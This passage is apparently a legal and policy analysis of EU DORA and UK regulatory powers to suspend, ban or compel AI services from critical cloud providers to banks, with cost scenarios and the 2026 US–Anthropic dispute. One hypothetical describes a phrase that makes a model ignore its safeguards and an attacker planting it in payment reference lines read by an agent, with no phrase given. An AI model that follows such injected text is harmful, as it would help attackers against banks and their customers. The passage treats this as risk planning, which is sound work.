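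These powers would be much less effective in an emergency. Six banks in the example buy the model directly from the cloud provider. If four were large euro area banks, one was Swedish and one was Danish, the ECB would decide for the four, and the Swedish and Danish supervisors would each decide for their own bank. If one supervisor took a week longer than the others, criminals could concentrate on any bank still using the model.

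The other four banks buy fraud-detection software from a specialist company, which runs the model on the same cloud. Article 42 refers to the use of a service "provided by" the critical provider. It is unclear whether that covers a bank that has no contract with the provider and may not know whose model it is using. A supervisor could probably deal with such a bank under Article 50, but it would first have to find out that the bank was affected.

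Even after regulators had issued every order, the cloud provider would still be running the model. Each bank would have to disconnect it from its own systems, and companies outside finance would keep using it. That is an advantage for hospitals and railways. But the orders would not be enough if the model had to stop everywhere, for example because someone had found a way to take control of it.

DORA therefore gives supervisors a credible way to move banks away from a provider over several months. The threat of losing those customers may persuade a provider to fix a problem it would otherwise ignore. If a fault does serious damage within hours, the authorities would depend on the banks' own decisions, Article 50 and the provider's willingness to cooperate.

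### What regulators have done so far

The oversight framework has been fully operational since January 2026, according to the ECB. By early December, no penalty payment, suspension or recommendation to a critical provider appeared to have become public. Business Quarter's 3 December account of the regime describes these powers but mentions no case of their use.

The Lead Overseer may still have issued recommendations. DORA requires public disclosure when a provider fails to answer a recommendation or gives inadequate reasons for rejecting it, but not when the provider agrees to make a change, so a recommendation that worked might never become known. The absence of published penalties is stronger evidence that none have been imposed, since the Lead Overseer must normally publish each one.

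The silence is also unsurprising given the timing. If the EBA had finished an inspection at the end of June 2026, it could have adopted its recommendations as late as the end of September, and the provider would then have had until the end of November to reply. A dispute from the first year of oversight might only now be reaching the point where the EBA has to name the company.

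## What UK regulators can order

UK regulators can order a critical provider itself to stop supplying a service with immediate effect, by giving a direction under section 312N of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. DORA gives no authority this power. If the ten banks in the fraud-checking case were British, the FCA could in principle tell the cloud provider at noon to withdraw the faulty model from them that afternoon. Under section 312R, a regulator can also publish a disciplinary notice banning a provider from serving finance altogether, but only after the provider has broken the rules and only if the ban will not endanger the financial system.

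### Directions

Each of the three UK regulators may direct a critical provider to take or refrain from an action whenever this appears "necessary or expedient" for advancing any of the regulator's objectives. "Expedient" is a low threshold because it requires only that the direction be useful. The provider need not have broken a rule or rejected a recommendation. The regulator can specify how and by when the provider must act, limit the direction to a fixed period, and revoke it at any time.

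A direction takes effect immediately, or on a date the regulator chooses, if the regulator reasonably considers that timing necessary. Otherwise, under section 312O of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, it takes effect only when the matter is no longer open to review, which could take months if there is an appeal. The regulator must give written reasons for the direction and its timing. In an emergency, the provider therefore has to stop before it can object. The regulator must then consider any objections and confirm, replace or revoke the direction.

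In *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), the Bank of England, PRA and FCA give a fairly modest example of a direction, which is requiring a provider to fix a risk that could cause harm. But they expect to use formal powers early if necessary, "not merely as a last resort", whereas a suspension under DORA is explicitly a last resort. Before using these powers, they are likely to consider how much risk the provider poses and whether it would act on a request.

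### Immunity from damages

A provider that cuts off banks would normally risk being sued by them. However, the provider and its staff are immune from damages for obeying a regulator's direction if it was given to resolve or reduce a threat to the stability or integrity of the UK financial system. The direction must state that purpose and explain the immunity.

The immunity does not cover bad faith or a breach of section 6(1) of the Human Rights Act 1998. That section binds public authorities, so the second exception would rarely matter to a cloud company.

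This should make a provider less reluctant to act quickly. In the earlier example, though, suspending the model for all ten banks cost them £2 million an hour, and they could not recover that money from a provider that was following such a direction.

The protection also has gaps. A direction that the FCA gives purely to protect consumers carries no immunity, so a provider's lawyers would want to see the statement about stability before the provider switched anything off. The immunity doesn't cover companies outside the regime either. If an undesignated AI developer agreed to withdraw a model version at the cloud provider's request, it would have to rely on its contracts for protection.

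### Disciplinary notices

A regulator that considers a provider in breach can publish a statement saying so or publish a disciplinary notice. The notice can ban the provider from serving financial firms, ban firms from continuing to use it or signing new contracts with it, or attach conditions to what it supplies. A bank that ignored such a ban would itself breach the Act.

A provider has not necessarily broken the regulators' rules if its model starts releasing payments to criminals. The rules require providers to manage changes to their systems, and the regulators want them to take reasonable steps to check updates before releasing them, but a provider could do both and still miss the fault. To establish a breach, a regulator would normally have to appoint investigators, and the Bank of England (2024) plans to commission outside technical experts where a case needs them.

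The procedure adds more time. The regulator must send a warning notice to the provider and to every financial firm the measure would cover, consider their replies, and then issue a decision notice. The provider or any of those firms can take the decision to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. The procedure has no emergency version, so a notice would almost certainly arrive too late to stop fraud that is already happening.

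Regulators also cannot fine a critical provider, because Parliament has not given them the power. Two respondents raised concerns about this when the FCA consulted on its enforcement policy, according to the Bank of England, PRA and FCA's *PS16/24* (2024). If a provider breaks the rules, regulators can criticise it publicly, impose conditions on its services or ban it.

### Whether a ban is ever usable

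Peter Grant, a Scottish National Party MP, saw a difficulty with the ban while Parliament was still debating the bill. If a company is critical because the system would collapse without it, Grant asked, was a ban not "the nuclear button that can never be used"? TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2022) records the exchange. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Treasury may designate a provider only if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system.
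2. A complete ban would disrupt those same services.
3. A regulator may publish a notice only if it is satisfied that doing so "will not threaten the stability of, or confidence in," that system.
4. So a regulator cannot completely ban a provider that the Treasury was right to designate.

The conclusion does not strictly follow, because "could" in the first premise is weaker than "will" in the third. The Treasury considers what might happen in a bad case, such as a sudden failure on the day most employers pay salaries, while the regulator considers one ban, on terms and a date it has chosen. A company's sudden failure could therefore endanger the system even if a carefully planned ban would not.

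This leaves less room than it seems to, because "threaten" refers to a risk. Most people would agree that a ban with a one-in-ten chance of causing a bank run threatens stability, even though it would probably do no harm. The regulator would have to rule out such a risk for a company whose failure the Treasury already thinks could be dangerous.

A regulator can more easily avoid the second premise by banning less. A notice can set different terms for different services and firms, and the Bank of England gives the example of restricting one service until the provider resolves certain issues. In the fraud-checking case, a regulator could ban the cloud provider from supplying the faulty model to banks without restricting their storage and other software.

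The financial system could probably withstand that. Regulators estimate that a major incident at one bank, TSB, in 2018 cost £387.5 million in 2023 prices, and the system survived it. At £2 million an hour, suspending the model for all ten banks would cost that much after about eight days. Cost is only a rough guide to instability, but the condition probably would not rule out a ban on a single model that banks can work without.

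A regulator can also phase a ban in. The Bank's policy is to consider whether other providers are available and whether firms need a transitional period to leave the provider in an orderly way. A ban on new contracts alone would disrupt hardly anyone at first, but neither it nor a phased ban would stop a fault that is already doing damage.

Andrew Griffith, the minister who answered Grant, argued that if several cloud companies offered identical services and one proved less resilient, regulators could direct firms to stop using that one without causing systemic risk (TheyWorkForYou). This is plausible for a ban with a long transition, but much less so for a sudden one, because cloud services are rarely identical and the remaining companies might not have enough capacity for everyone. Five respondents to the FCA's consultation similarly said that enforcement, and bans in particular, could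 harm firms and their customers. The FCA accepted that firms might struggle to find an alternative.

Grant was therefore right about an immediate, complete ban on a large cloud provider, but a narrow or gradual ban could well meet the condition.

The condition has another odd effect, which was not raised in the debate. Because it does not mention the harm of leaving a service on, it could block a ban that would do less harm. Suppose that a faulty model is draining so many accounts that customers are losing confidence in their banks, and that a ban would also cause alarm, but less. Read literally, the law forbids the ban because it would threaten confidence, even though doing nothing would be worse. A regulator could sensibly argue that a ban which reduces the overall danger does not "threaten" anything, but relying on that reading is risky when the provider can appeal.

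### Using a direction instead

Section 312N contains no such condition. A regulator's direction to a provider to "refrain from" supplying a model to banks would have much the same effect as a ban, and the regulator could weigh the harm of stopping supply against the harm of continuing it.

Each regulator's objectives still limit what it can order. The Bank of England's relevant objective is financial stability, so it could hardly justify a direction that it expected to make the system less stable overall. The PRA has to promote the safety of the firms it supervises and help protect insurance policyholders. The FCA's objectives are to protect consumers, the integrity of the financial system and competition. An FCA direction to protect customers from fraud might therefore be lawful even if it carried some risk to stability.

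A provider could object that Parliament put bans in section 312R, subject to a breach requirement and a stability condition, and that a regulator should not avoid both by calling a ban a direction. This objection would be stronger the longer the direction lasts. It would be strong against an order to leave the UK financial market permanently, but weak against a six-hour emergency suspension meant to contain a danger rather than punish anyone.

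### Consultation, appeals and property rights

Before using either power, a regulator must consult the other two. The Act makes no exception for emergencies, but it sets no minimum time for consultation, so a short call would presumably be enough. The FCA and Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) sets up a forum for these consultations. Its members must have enough authority to make decisions for their regulators, but the forum itself cannot issue orders.

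The regulators expect to agree on most uses of their powers, but each may act alone, and none has the final say. If the FCA wanted to suspend the fraud-checking model to protect customers, and the PRA feared that this would stop two banks from making payments, the FCA could hear the PRA's objection and suspend the model anyway. In theory, the PRA could then direct the provider to restore the service. Under the memorandum, the regulators should try to avoid such incompatible actions.

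Only the provider can challenge a direction in the Upper Tribunal. A bank that loses its fraud checks because of a direction cannot, although it could if the regulator had used a disciplinary notice instead. The bank would probably have to ask a court for judicial review. An appeal does not automatically suspend an immediate direction, but the provider could ask the Tribunal to suspend it.

Human rights law also protects companies' property. The regulators are public authorities, so any interference with it must pursue a proper aim by proportionate means and strike a fair balance with the public interest, as HM Treasury's *ECHR Memorandum for the Bill as brought from the House of Commons* (2022) explains. The memorandum covers only the parts of the bill that might interfere with rights in a new or significant way, and those on critical third parties are not among them. A short suspension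 backed by evidence should pass this test quite easily, but an order to withdraw every model a company sells, based on a suspicion about one of them, probably would not.

### Providers based abroad

Of the four cloud companies designated in July 2026, Oracle's is British, Microsoft's and Google's are Irish, and Amazon's is based in Luxembourg. The Treasury told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that it had tried to identify "the most relevant entity" in each group, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Regulators can demand information from the rest of the group, but they can enforce their rules only against the designated company. If the engineers who control a model work for the American parent, the designated company has to get them to act.

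UK regulators ask a foreign critical provider only for a British address where they can send documents, whereas DORA requires it to set up an EU subsidiary. The address prevents a provider from claiming that an urgent direction never arrived, but it doesn't give a court any assets to seize.

If a provider ignored a direction, the FCA's *Critical Third Parties (Statement of Policy Relating to Disciplinary Measures) Instrument 2024* (2024) would allow enforcement action. But the FCA has no power to fine, so its strongest sanction is a disciplinary notice, to which the stability condition again applies. A provider that the financial system cannot do without could therefore have less to fear from defying a direction than a smaller provider.

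A court order might be more effective. The 2023 bill's clause *Critical third parties* adapted the Act's existing section on injunctions to the new regime, which suggests that Parliament expected regulators to be able to ask a court to stop a breach. A British injunction would not automatically be enforceable in Dublin or Luxembourg, but a company with a large British business would find it awkward to disobey one.

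The British immunity from damages may also be weaker abroad. A New York court hearing a claim under a New York contract might not recognise it. In the 2022 debate, Griffith called international immunity a "complex question" and promised to write to Grant about it.

A provider would still be unlikely to defy an order. A global cloud company depends on the trust of regulators in many countries, and it would gain little by continuing to supply a model that is helping criminals. Regulators can also use their older powers over the firms they supervise to order British banks to stop using a service, which requires no help from the provider.

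### Customers outside finance

The bans in a disciplinary notice cover only services to financial firms, but its conditions and limits can apply to any service the provider supplies. Section 312N is broader still. Read literally, a direction to "do anything" could include cutting off hospitals' and railways' access to a model.

The regulator would still have to show how cutting off customers outside finance would advance a financial objective. Usually it could not, since a hospital's use of a model, for example, does not endanger any bank. It might be able to if attackers had taken control of the model and were using accounts outside finance to break into banks, because cutting off only the banks' access would not stop them.

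Even in that case, the order would be open to challenge. The regulators say they oversee providers for their systemic services to finance, and a financial regulator knows little about what a hospital would lose. DORA explicitly requires the Lead Overseer to minimise disruption to customers outside finance. The UK Act gives regulators no equivalent instruction, so they would have to rely on the general duty to act proportionately.

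### If the AI developer is designated

Suppose the Treasury has designated the AI developer, which runs the model itself. With the original fraud figures, suspending the model for all ten banks would cost more than leaving it on, so a regulator should not order a suspension. It could instead direct the developer to halt further updates, assign engineers to the fault and restore the previous version if a copy still exists.

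If criminals were taking £5 million an hour, an immediate suspension would cost £8 million, against £12 million for waiting until the banks had moved their fraud checks. But if the regulators took two hours to consult one another and write the direction, the saving would be halved. The total would be £10 million, from two hours of expected losses at £3 million an hour and then two hours of suspension at £2 million an hour. Regulators could avoid much of that delay by drafting the direction in advance and agreeing who may sign it at night.

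The direction could impose a coarse halt for four hours, with an exemption for each bank that confirms it has moved its fraud checks. This would work only if the developer could identify the ten banks among its customers, including those that use the model through another company's software.

### If only the cloud company is designated

In this case, a UK regulator could not direct the AI developer, but it could direct the cloud provider to stop offering the model to British banks. It could also order the provider to return to the earlier version, if the provider still held that version and its licence allowed this. The immunity would protect the provider if the developer sued for lost income.

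A direction telling the cloud provider to stop serving banks would not cover the four banks that buy fraud-detection software, because the provider's customer is the software company. The regulator could name the software company in the direction, since section 312N is not confined to services for financial firms. If a disciplinary notice banned the cloud provider, the ban would not cover its sales to the software company, which is not a financial firm, but a condition or limit in the notice could.

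The cloud provider might argue that access to the model is not one of its systemic services. The regulator could reasonably reply that, although most of the regulators' rules apply only to systemic services, the power of direction has no such limit. The regulator's position would be stronger if the Treasury had designated the developer.

The biggest weakness is that the cloud provider can withdraw the model but cannot repair it. The developer could keep selling the model through other clouds, so a bank with a second supplier might switch to the same faulty version within minutes. If the developer refused to cooperate, regulators would have to warn or order banks not to use the model.

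### Policy and practice so far

The regulators have said little about when they would stop a service. *SS6/24* (Bank of England, PRA and FCA, 2024) repeats their shared objective, which is to manage risks from a failure or disruption at a critical provider. That objective is hard to apply to a disruption that the regulators order themselves. When one respondent asked exactly when the FCA would impose conditions or limits on a provider's services, the FCA replied that it could not say in advance. That is understandable for a new regime, but it gives banks little help in preparing for a halt.

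Neither power appeared to have been used by early December 2026. The evidence is good for disciplinary notices, because regulators must publish them, but weaker for directions, because section 312N does not require publication and a provider might prefer to comply quietly. A completed disciplinary case would have been surprising, since the first four companies had been under the rules for less than five months and the next five for less than three weeks.

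### The EU and UK powers compared

On paper, the UK has the better emergency power because a regulator can order a critical provider directly. An EU suspension order is much slower, but it goes to banks, which are under their supervisors' authority and know what they use the model for. A UK direction is faster partly because it bypasses the banks. As a result, a provider that cannot tell fraud checks from loan summaries may have to stop both.

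| | EU: suspension under Article 42 of DORA | UK: direction | UK: disciplinary notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | The financial entity | The critical provider | The provider, financial firms or both |
| Speed | About 90 days in the faster version of the earlier example | Immediate if necessary | Probably months |
| Threshold | Last resort, when a bank has not dealt with a risk identified at the provider | Necessary or expedient for one of the regulator's objectives | A breach by the provider, and no threat to stability or confidence |
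| Liability for obeying | No special immunity in Article 42 | Immunity from damages if the purpose is to reduce a threat to the system | No special immunity in section 312R |

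## Whether regulators could hold back a halt decided by someone else

Most of those who can stop an AI service do not have to ask a financial regulator first. The AI developer may withdraw a model because it has found a dangerous fault or the model no longer makes money. The cloud provider may cut off a developer that has not paid its bills or has been hacked. A court may order a model off the market in a copyright dispute. A foreign government may forbid a company to serve certain customers, as in the reported US ban on foreigners using Claude Mythos. In the EU, the authority that enforces the AI Act, the bloc's general AI law, can also ask for a model's withdrawal.

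A regulator's options for delaying a halt depend partly on the reason for it. A developer might keep an unprofitable model running for another month if paid to do so. A developer worried about safety would want evidence that the danger is under control. A company obeying a court or a government may have no choice but to halt.

### The European Commission's power over AI models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission alone is responsible for enforcing them. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that the Commission does this through its AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask a model's provider, normally the AI developer, to meet its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

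These last three measures would affect banks differently. A restriction might only prevent new customers from getting the model. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, not models. By analogy, a withdrawal would stop further supply of the model, while a recall would also disable it for customers who already use it. The difference between withdrawal and recall is smaller for a model that banks use over a network, because every answer is a new act of supply.

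The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, do not appear to have changed this power. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no amendments to Article 93. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 93 uses the word "request", but Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

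The Commission must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern before it can request measures to reduce a risk. *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Read literally, Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway, since a developer could challenge a recall in court.

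Article 93 does not require the Commission to consult financial regulators or give users time to leave. Its term "systemic risk" refers to dangers from very capable models, for example to public health or security, rather than to systemic risk in the banking sense. A model could pose such a danger while checking payments perfectly well.

Still, the procedure leaves room for a compromise. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking it to act. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A developer could therefore offer to withdraw a model from the public at once and from banks a few days later. The Commission would have to accept that the delay was safe, and somebody would have to tell it which banks needed the time.

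### Ordering a supplier to continue

A UK regulator could use a direction under section 312N to require a critical provider to supply a model for another two days or to give a month's notice before withdrawing it. If the regulator revoked the direction after 20 hours, the provider should keep its protection from damages for those 20 hours, because revocation does not affect the validity of what the provider has already done.

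The section does not specify who pays. That hardly matters for two days' service from a large cloud company, but a developer that is closing down may be unable to pay its staff or its electricity bill, and a direction would not provide the money. Regulators might have to persuade the banks to pay in advance.

A direction also cannot keep a model running if nobody under the regulators' authority has a copy. UK regulators could order a designated cloud provider to keep running a copy it holds under licence. But if the developer runs the model itself and is not designated, the cloud provider has no copy to run. No specialist AI developer has been designated so far, so the power is weakest against the companies most likely to decide that a model is unsafe.

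### Planning for an ending

The UK regulators also require a critical provider to have measures ready for the termination of any systemic service, "for any reason" (FCA, *CTPS 4.9 Requirement 8*). These measures must include arrangements to end the service in an orderly and timely way, transfer it to someone else where applicable, and return firms' assets in an accessible form.

"For any reason" is usefully broad, because it covers a foreign order as well as a commercial decision. But the rule sets no minimum notice, so a provider with a good plan may still stop service immediately. The rule also suits storage better than AI. A bank can move its customer records to another cloud company, but not a model it has been renting. It could take the agent's instructions and the logs of past decisions, which would at least help it test a replacement.

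Financial regulators have a rule that stops suppliers from abandoning a bank in trouble, but it does not help if the supplier is the one in trouble. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Details of Operational Continuity Arrangements* covers contracts for critical services. As long as the bank pays, it is entitled to keep receiving those services during its own restructuring or resolution (the procedure by which authorities deal with a failing bank).

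### DORA's contract terms

DORA relies on contracts. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 28 DORA*, which reproduces the text of Articles 28 to 30, shows that every ICT contract must include minimum notice periods for termination. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also require the supplier to warn the bank of any development that might materially affect its ability to deliver, and set a "mandatory adequate transition period" during which the supplier keeps the service going while the bank moves elsewhere.

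This comes close to what a regulator would want, but the supplier's promise is to the bank. If the supplier breaks it, the bank can claim damages or ask a court to order continued service. A competent authority can penalise a bank whose contract lacks the clause, but neither article lets it order the supplier to honour the clause. DORA does not appear to give that power elsewhere either, since a suspension under Article 42 can only end a bank's use of a service.

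The clause may not apply to a model's withdrawal. In the fraud-checking case, six banks have a contract with the cloud provider for a wide range of services. If one model disappears from the catalogue, the contract continues, and the provider could argue that nothing has ended. A bank would do better to name the model in its contract and agree a notice period for that model alone.

Even a well-written contract between a bank and a cloud provider may not bind the AI developer. The provider can promise banks six months' notice, but if the developer cuts the provider off without warning, the provider can only break its promise and perhaps pay compensation. The promise is worth little unless the provider's contract with the developer requires the same notice, and the banks do not negotiate that contract.

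For critical or important functions, Article 28 requires a bank to have a tested exit plan, identify alternatives, and prepare contingency measures to keep its business running. A bank that has done this properly might not need the supplier's cooperation at all. The table shows how each of these tools would apply to a supplier that wants to stop today.

| Tool | What it gives the banks | Main weakness |
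|---|---|---|
| UK direction to continue | A binding order, with immediate effect if necessary | It can go only to a critical provider |
| UK rule on termination | A plan for an orderly ending and the return of data | It sets no minimum notice |
| DORA notice and transition clauses | A legal claim against the supplier | A court may take weeks, and the developer may have no contract with the bank |
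| DORA exit plan | A fallback, if the bank has tested it | The plan may assume months, not hours |
| UK rule on failing banks | Continued supply while the bank is in resolution or restructuring | It does not apply when only the supplier is in trouble |

### The US government and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government ordered a broad halt to its own use of Anthropic's AI. The Pentagon had wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it did not give way within three days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). As an alternative, Hegseth raised the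 Defense Production Act, under which the government might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

The same official considered both banning the service and forcing its supply, and the government chose the ban. Fortune (2026) reported that on 27 February President Trump directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. The formal decision followed on 3 March, and a memorandum two days later gave Pentagon departments 180 days to remove the company's products.

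Many agencies did not use the extra time. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude almost at once, and the General Services Administration suspended it on a platform that other agencies use. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reported that NASA planned to meet the six-month deadline, while the health department had disabled Claude but was still waiting for guidance on systems built on it. Similarly, if a financial regulator won a two-day delay from a supplier, cautious banks might still switch the model off in the first hour and overload the alternatives.

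### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. On 26 March the California court blocked the directives and one of the designations while it considered the case. On 27 August it ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that Anthropic had received no fair process beforehand, and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

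On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld, 2–1, the parallel designation under the other statute. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims.

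The two rulings reach conflicting results, but both can stand. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon itself argued in September that the designations were "distinct agency actions". In practice, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under one law but not the other, and civilian agencies cannot enforce the president's ban.

The appeal depended largely on whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The majority read "deny" in the statute as declining to grant or allow something, so a supplier's openly stated limits could count as such a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the majority's reading creates uncertainty for any technology company that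 sells to the government. CCIA is an industry association that supported Anthropic in the case, but the worry is reasonable. On this reading, a government might have grounds to exclude a developer that reserves the right to withdraw a model for safety reasons.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed other rulings that favoured the executive.

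For anyone who depends on a halted service, timing matters as much as the outcome. The California court took 17 days from the filing of the lawsuit to issue its first order, which is fast for litigation. The appeals court took four weeks to refuse an emergency request to suspend the other designation. Either wait would be too long for a bank that needed its payments to work within days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the Pentagon during a war.

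### What happened at financial agencies

The US Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency all acted on the president's directive. The Treasury moved about 100 engineers to other companies' coding tools, and a spokesman told FedScoop that the move had "proceeded easily". SEC staff were told to hide Claude so that nobody could use it. These halts applied to the agencies' own offices and did not affect services to banks.

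The FHFA went further when its director, Bill Pulte, announced that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee a large share of American mortgages, would stop using Anthropic's products. Inman (2026) noted that the announcement indicated no immediate change to how the companies assess or issue mortgages. The FHFA regulates both companies and has also controlled them as conservator since 2008, so it had more power over them than a regulator normally has over a bank.

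The government argued that judges could not restrain the FHFA's acts as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Anthropic did not respond to that argument, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California limited its permanent injunction to the FHFA itself. The Treasury is free to use Claude again, but the ruling does not undo a ban that the FHFA imposed on the two companies as their conservator.

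No bank appears to have suffered a serious disruption, but Hegseth's original announcement could have affected banks in Europe. It forbade any company doing business with the US military to have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the US military and also offer Claude on their clouds. Taken literally, the order would have required them to stop offering Claude to any customer, including a bank in Frankfurt that had never dealt with the Pentagon. The California court found that Hegseth had no authority to order this wider boycott.

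The dispute is good evidence that a government can suddenly halt an AI service for reasons unrelated to a technical fault. It is weak evidence of how easily banks could cope, because the affected uses were mostly coding, drafting and internal chatbots, and some agencies had prepared. The State Department's chatbot could run on several models, and officials switched it to one from OpenAI, according to The Jerusalem Post. A bank would need to do far more testing before replacing a model that decides whether to release payments.

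The three financial agencies carried out the president's order. No financial regulator tried to hold back the halt, so this case provides no evidence about whether one could.

The California court accepted undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems. This matters for banks because, if a cloud provider runs a developer's model under a similar arrangement, the developer has to ask the provider to switch it off. A UK regulator could then send a direction to the cloud provider, as a designated company.

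### A request for 48 hours

Suppose the ten banks in the fraud-checking case are British and have dismissed the staff and retired the older filters that could replace the agent. At nine one evening, the AI developer discovers that a certain phrase makes the model ignore its safeguards and help the user break into companies' computer networks. The developer wants to withdraw the model that night. The Bank of England fears the banks would have to hold most of their payments, and asks the developer to wait 48 hours.

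The developer's best argument is that the danger extends well beyond the banks. The developer may be unable to repair the fault in two days, and if one attacker posts the phrase online, thousands could use it within an hour. The theft of a database can't be undone, while a delayed salary can still be paid on Thursday. The Bank knows about payments but not about hospitals or power stations, so it doesn't know about everyone it is asking the developer to put at risk.

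The Bank's best argument is that stopping would almost certainly cause harm, while the attack may never happen. Nobody outside the developer is known to have found the phrase. If wages and rents do not arrive, some people will be unable to buy food or medicine, and worried customers may start to move their money. A two-day delay would let the banks bring in staff and test another model, and the developer would still get its withdrawal afterwards.

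Whether to stop immediately or wait depends heavily on the chance of an attack. In an invented example, stopping tonight costs the banks and their customers £240 million, while stopping after 48 hours' preparation costs £40 million. If attackers find the phrase in the meantime, they do £4 billion of damage. Waiting is better when p × D < S − N, where p is the chance of an attack during the delay, D is the damage, S is the cost of a sudden stop and N is the cost of a prepared one. Here S − N is £200 million, so the two sides should wait only if p is below 5%.

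The developer puts the chance of an attack at 10% and the Bank puts it at 2%. Neither could prove its figure in an evening. But they could instead withdraw the model from everyone except the ten banks. Suppose this cuts the chance to a twentieth of its previous level, because far fewer people could send requests to the model.

| Choice | Expected cost at a 10% chance | Expected cost at a 2% chance |
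|---|---|---|
| Withdraw from everyone tonight | £240 million | £240 million |
| Keep the model on for everyone for 48 hours | £440 million | £120 million |
| Keep it on only for the ten banks | £60 million | £44 million |

The exemption costs least under either estimate, so the two sides could agree on it without settling their disagreement. The figures leave out the cost to hospitals and others that lose the model tonight, but that cost would be the same with or without the exemption.

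It would work only if the developer could find the ten banks quickly, including the four that use the model through a software company. It would also fail if criminals could put the phrase in the reference line of a payment, where the agent would read it. The banks would have to know the phrase to filter it out, and each person who learns it makes a leak more likely. The developer might reasonably agree to 12 hours at a time instead of 48, with the right to stop at the first sign of an attack.

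### Who would be liable, and whose order would win

The Bank could currently only ask the developer for an exemption, since the developer is not designated. A developer that agreed would be knowingly supplying a dangerous model without immunity. If an attack followed, the victims' lawyers would have a record of when the developer knew the model was dangerous. The developer's own lawyers might well advise it to refuse, even if the exemption would be better for everyone else.

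If the Treasury had designated the developer, the Bank could order the 48 hours and state that the purpose was to reduce a threat to financial stability. The order might suit the developer better than the request, because the developer could not be sued for damages in Britain for obeying it. The victims would bear the loss or seek compensation elsewhere.

Section 312N does not extend that protection to the provider's parent company. If the Treasury had designated an Irish subsidiary while engineers at the American parent kept the model running, a victim could try suing the parent. The immunity covers only claims for damages, so it would not stop the European Commission from imposing a fine or protect the developer from punishment for disobeying a court. If a British judge had ordered the withdrawal, the Bank would probably have to ask the judge for more time.

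The Commission might also want the model recalled the same night. The developer could satisfy both authorities by switching the model off in the EU and leaving it on for the ten British banks, if it could separate its customers by country. A bank with branches in both London and Paris would be harder to assign to one country. If the ten banks were in the EU instead, the ECB could press the developer and the Commission for a delay, but it could not order one.

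The hardest case would be a US government order to cut off foreign users immediately. An American developer would almost certainly obey, because it could face severe penalties at home if it refused, and a British direction would be no defence there. The Bank could still direct a designated cloud company to run a copy of the model it already held in London, but all four cloud companies on the UK list have American parents, which are also subject to US orders. If the developer obeyed, the ten banks would not have the 48 hours, and their payments would depend on whatever fallback they had already tested.

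## How a decision would be made during an incident

At 8 a.m. on a Tuesday, the AI developer updates its model, and the fraud-checking agent starts freezing the accounts of honest customers. Ten banks use the agent, but only six have moved to the new version, four in the euro area and two in Britain. At each of the six, the agent wrongly freezes about 300 accounts an hour, and staff can check and release 50 an hour. The EU and the UK have both designated the cloud provider as critical, but not the developer.

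### The first hour

By 9 a.m. each bank can see that freezes have risen sharply, but not why. The developer knows that it changed the model but cannot see the banks' accounts. The cloud provider sees the model answering every request promptly. Regulators probably don't know about the problem, and nobody has to tell them yet.

A wave of real fraud would look much the same from inside a bank, and the agent would then be right to freeze accounts. That possibility is now harder to dismiss. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reports that the agency warned in November that AI was industrialising attacks and shortening the time attackers take to exploit vulnerabilities.

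At this point only the banks can sensibly decide anything. Each can remove the agent's power to freeze accounts without asking a supplier or a supervisor, and this is the narrowest kind of halt. Suppose two of the six banks do this at 10 a.m. Each has 600 frozen accounts to release, which takes its staff 12 hours. The other four let the agent keep freezing accounts because they fear a real attack.

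### The rest of the first day

One of the euro area banks classifies the incident as major at 2 p.m., so DORA gives it four hours, until 6 p.m., to notify its competent authority. A bank that is unsure how to classify an incident can take longer, and if it classifies the incident as major after DORA's usual 24-hour limit, it still has four hours from the classification to report. A large euro area bank sends its report to the national authority, which passes it to the ECB. The first report may contain little information about the cause.

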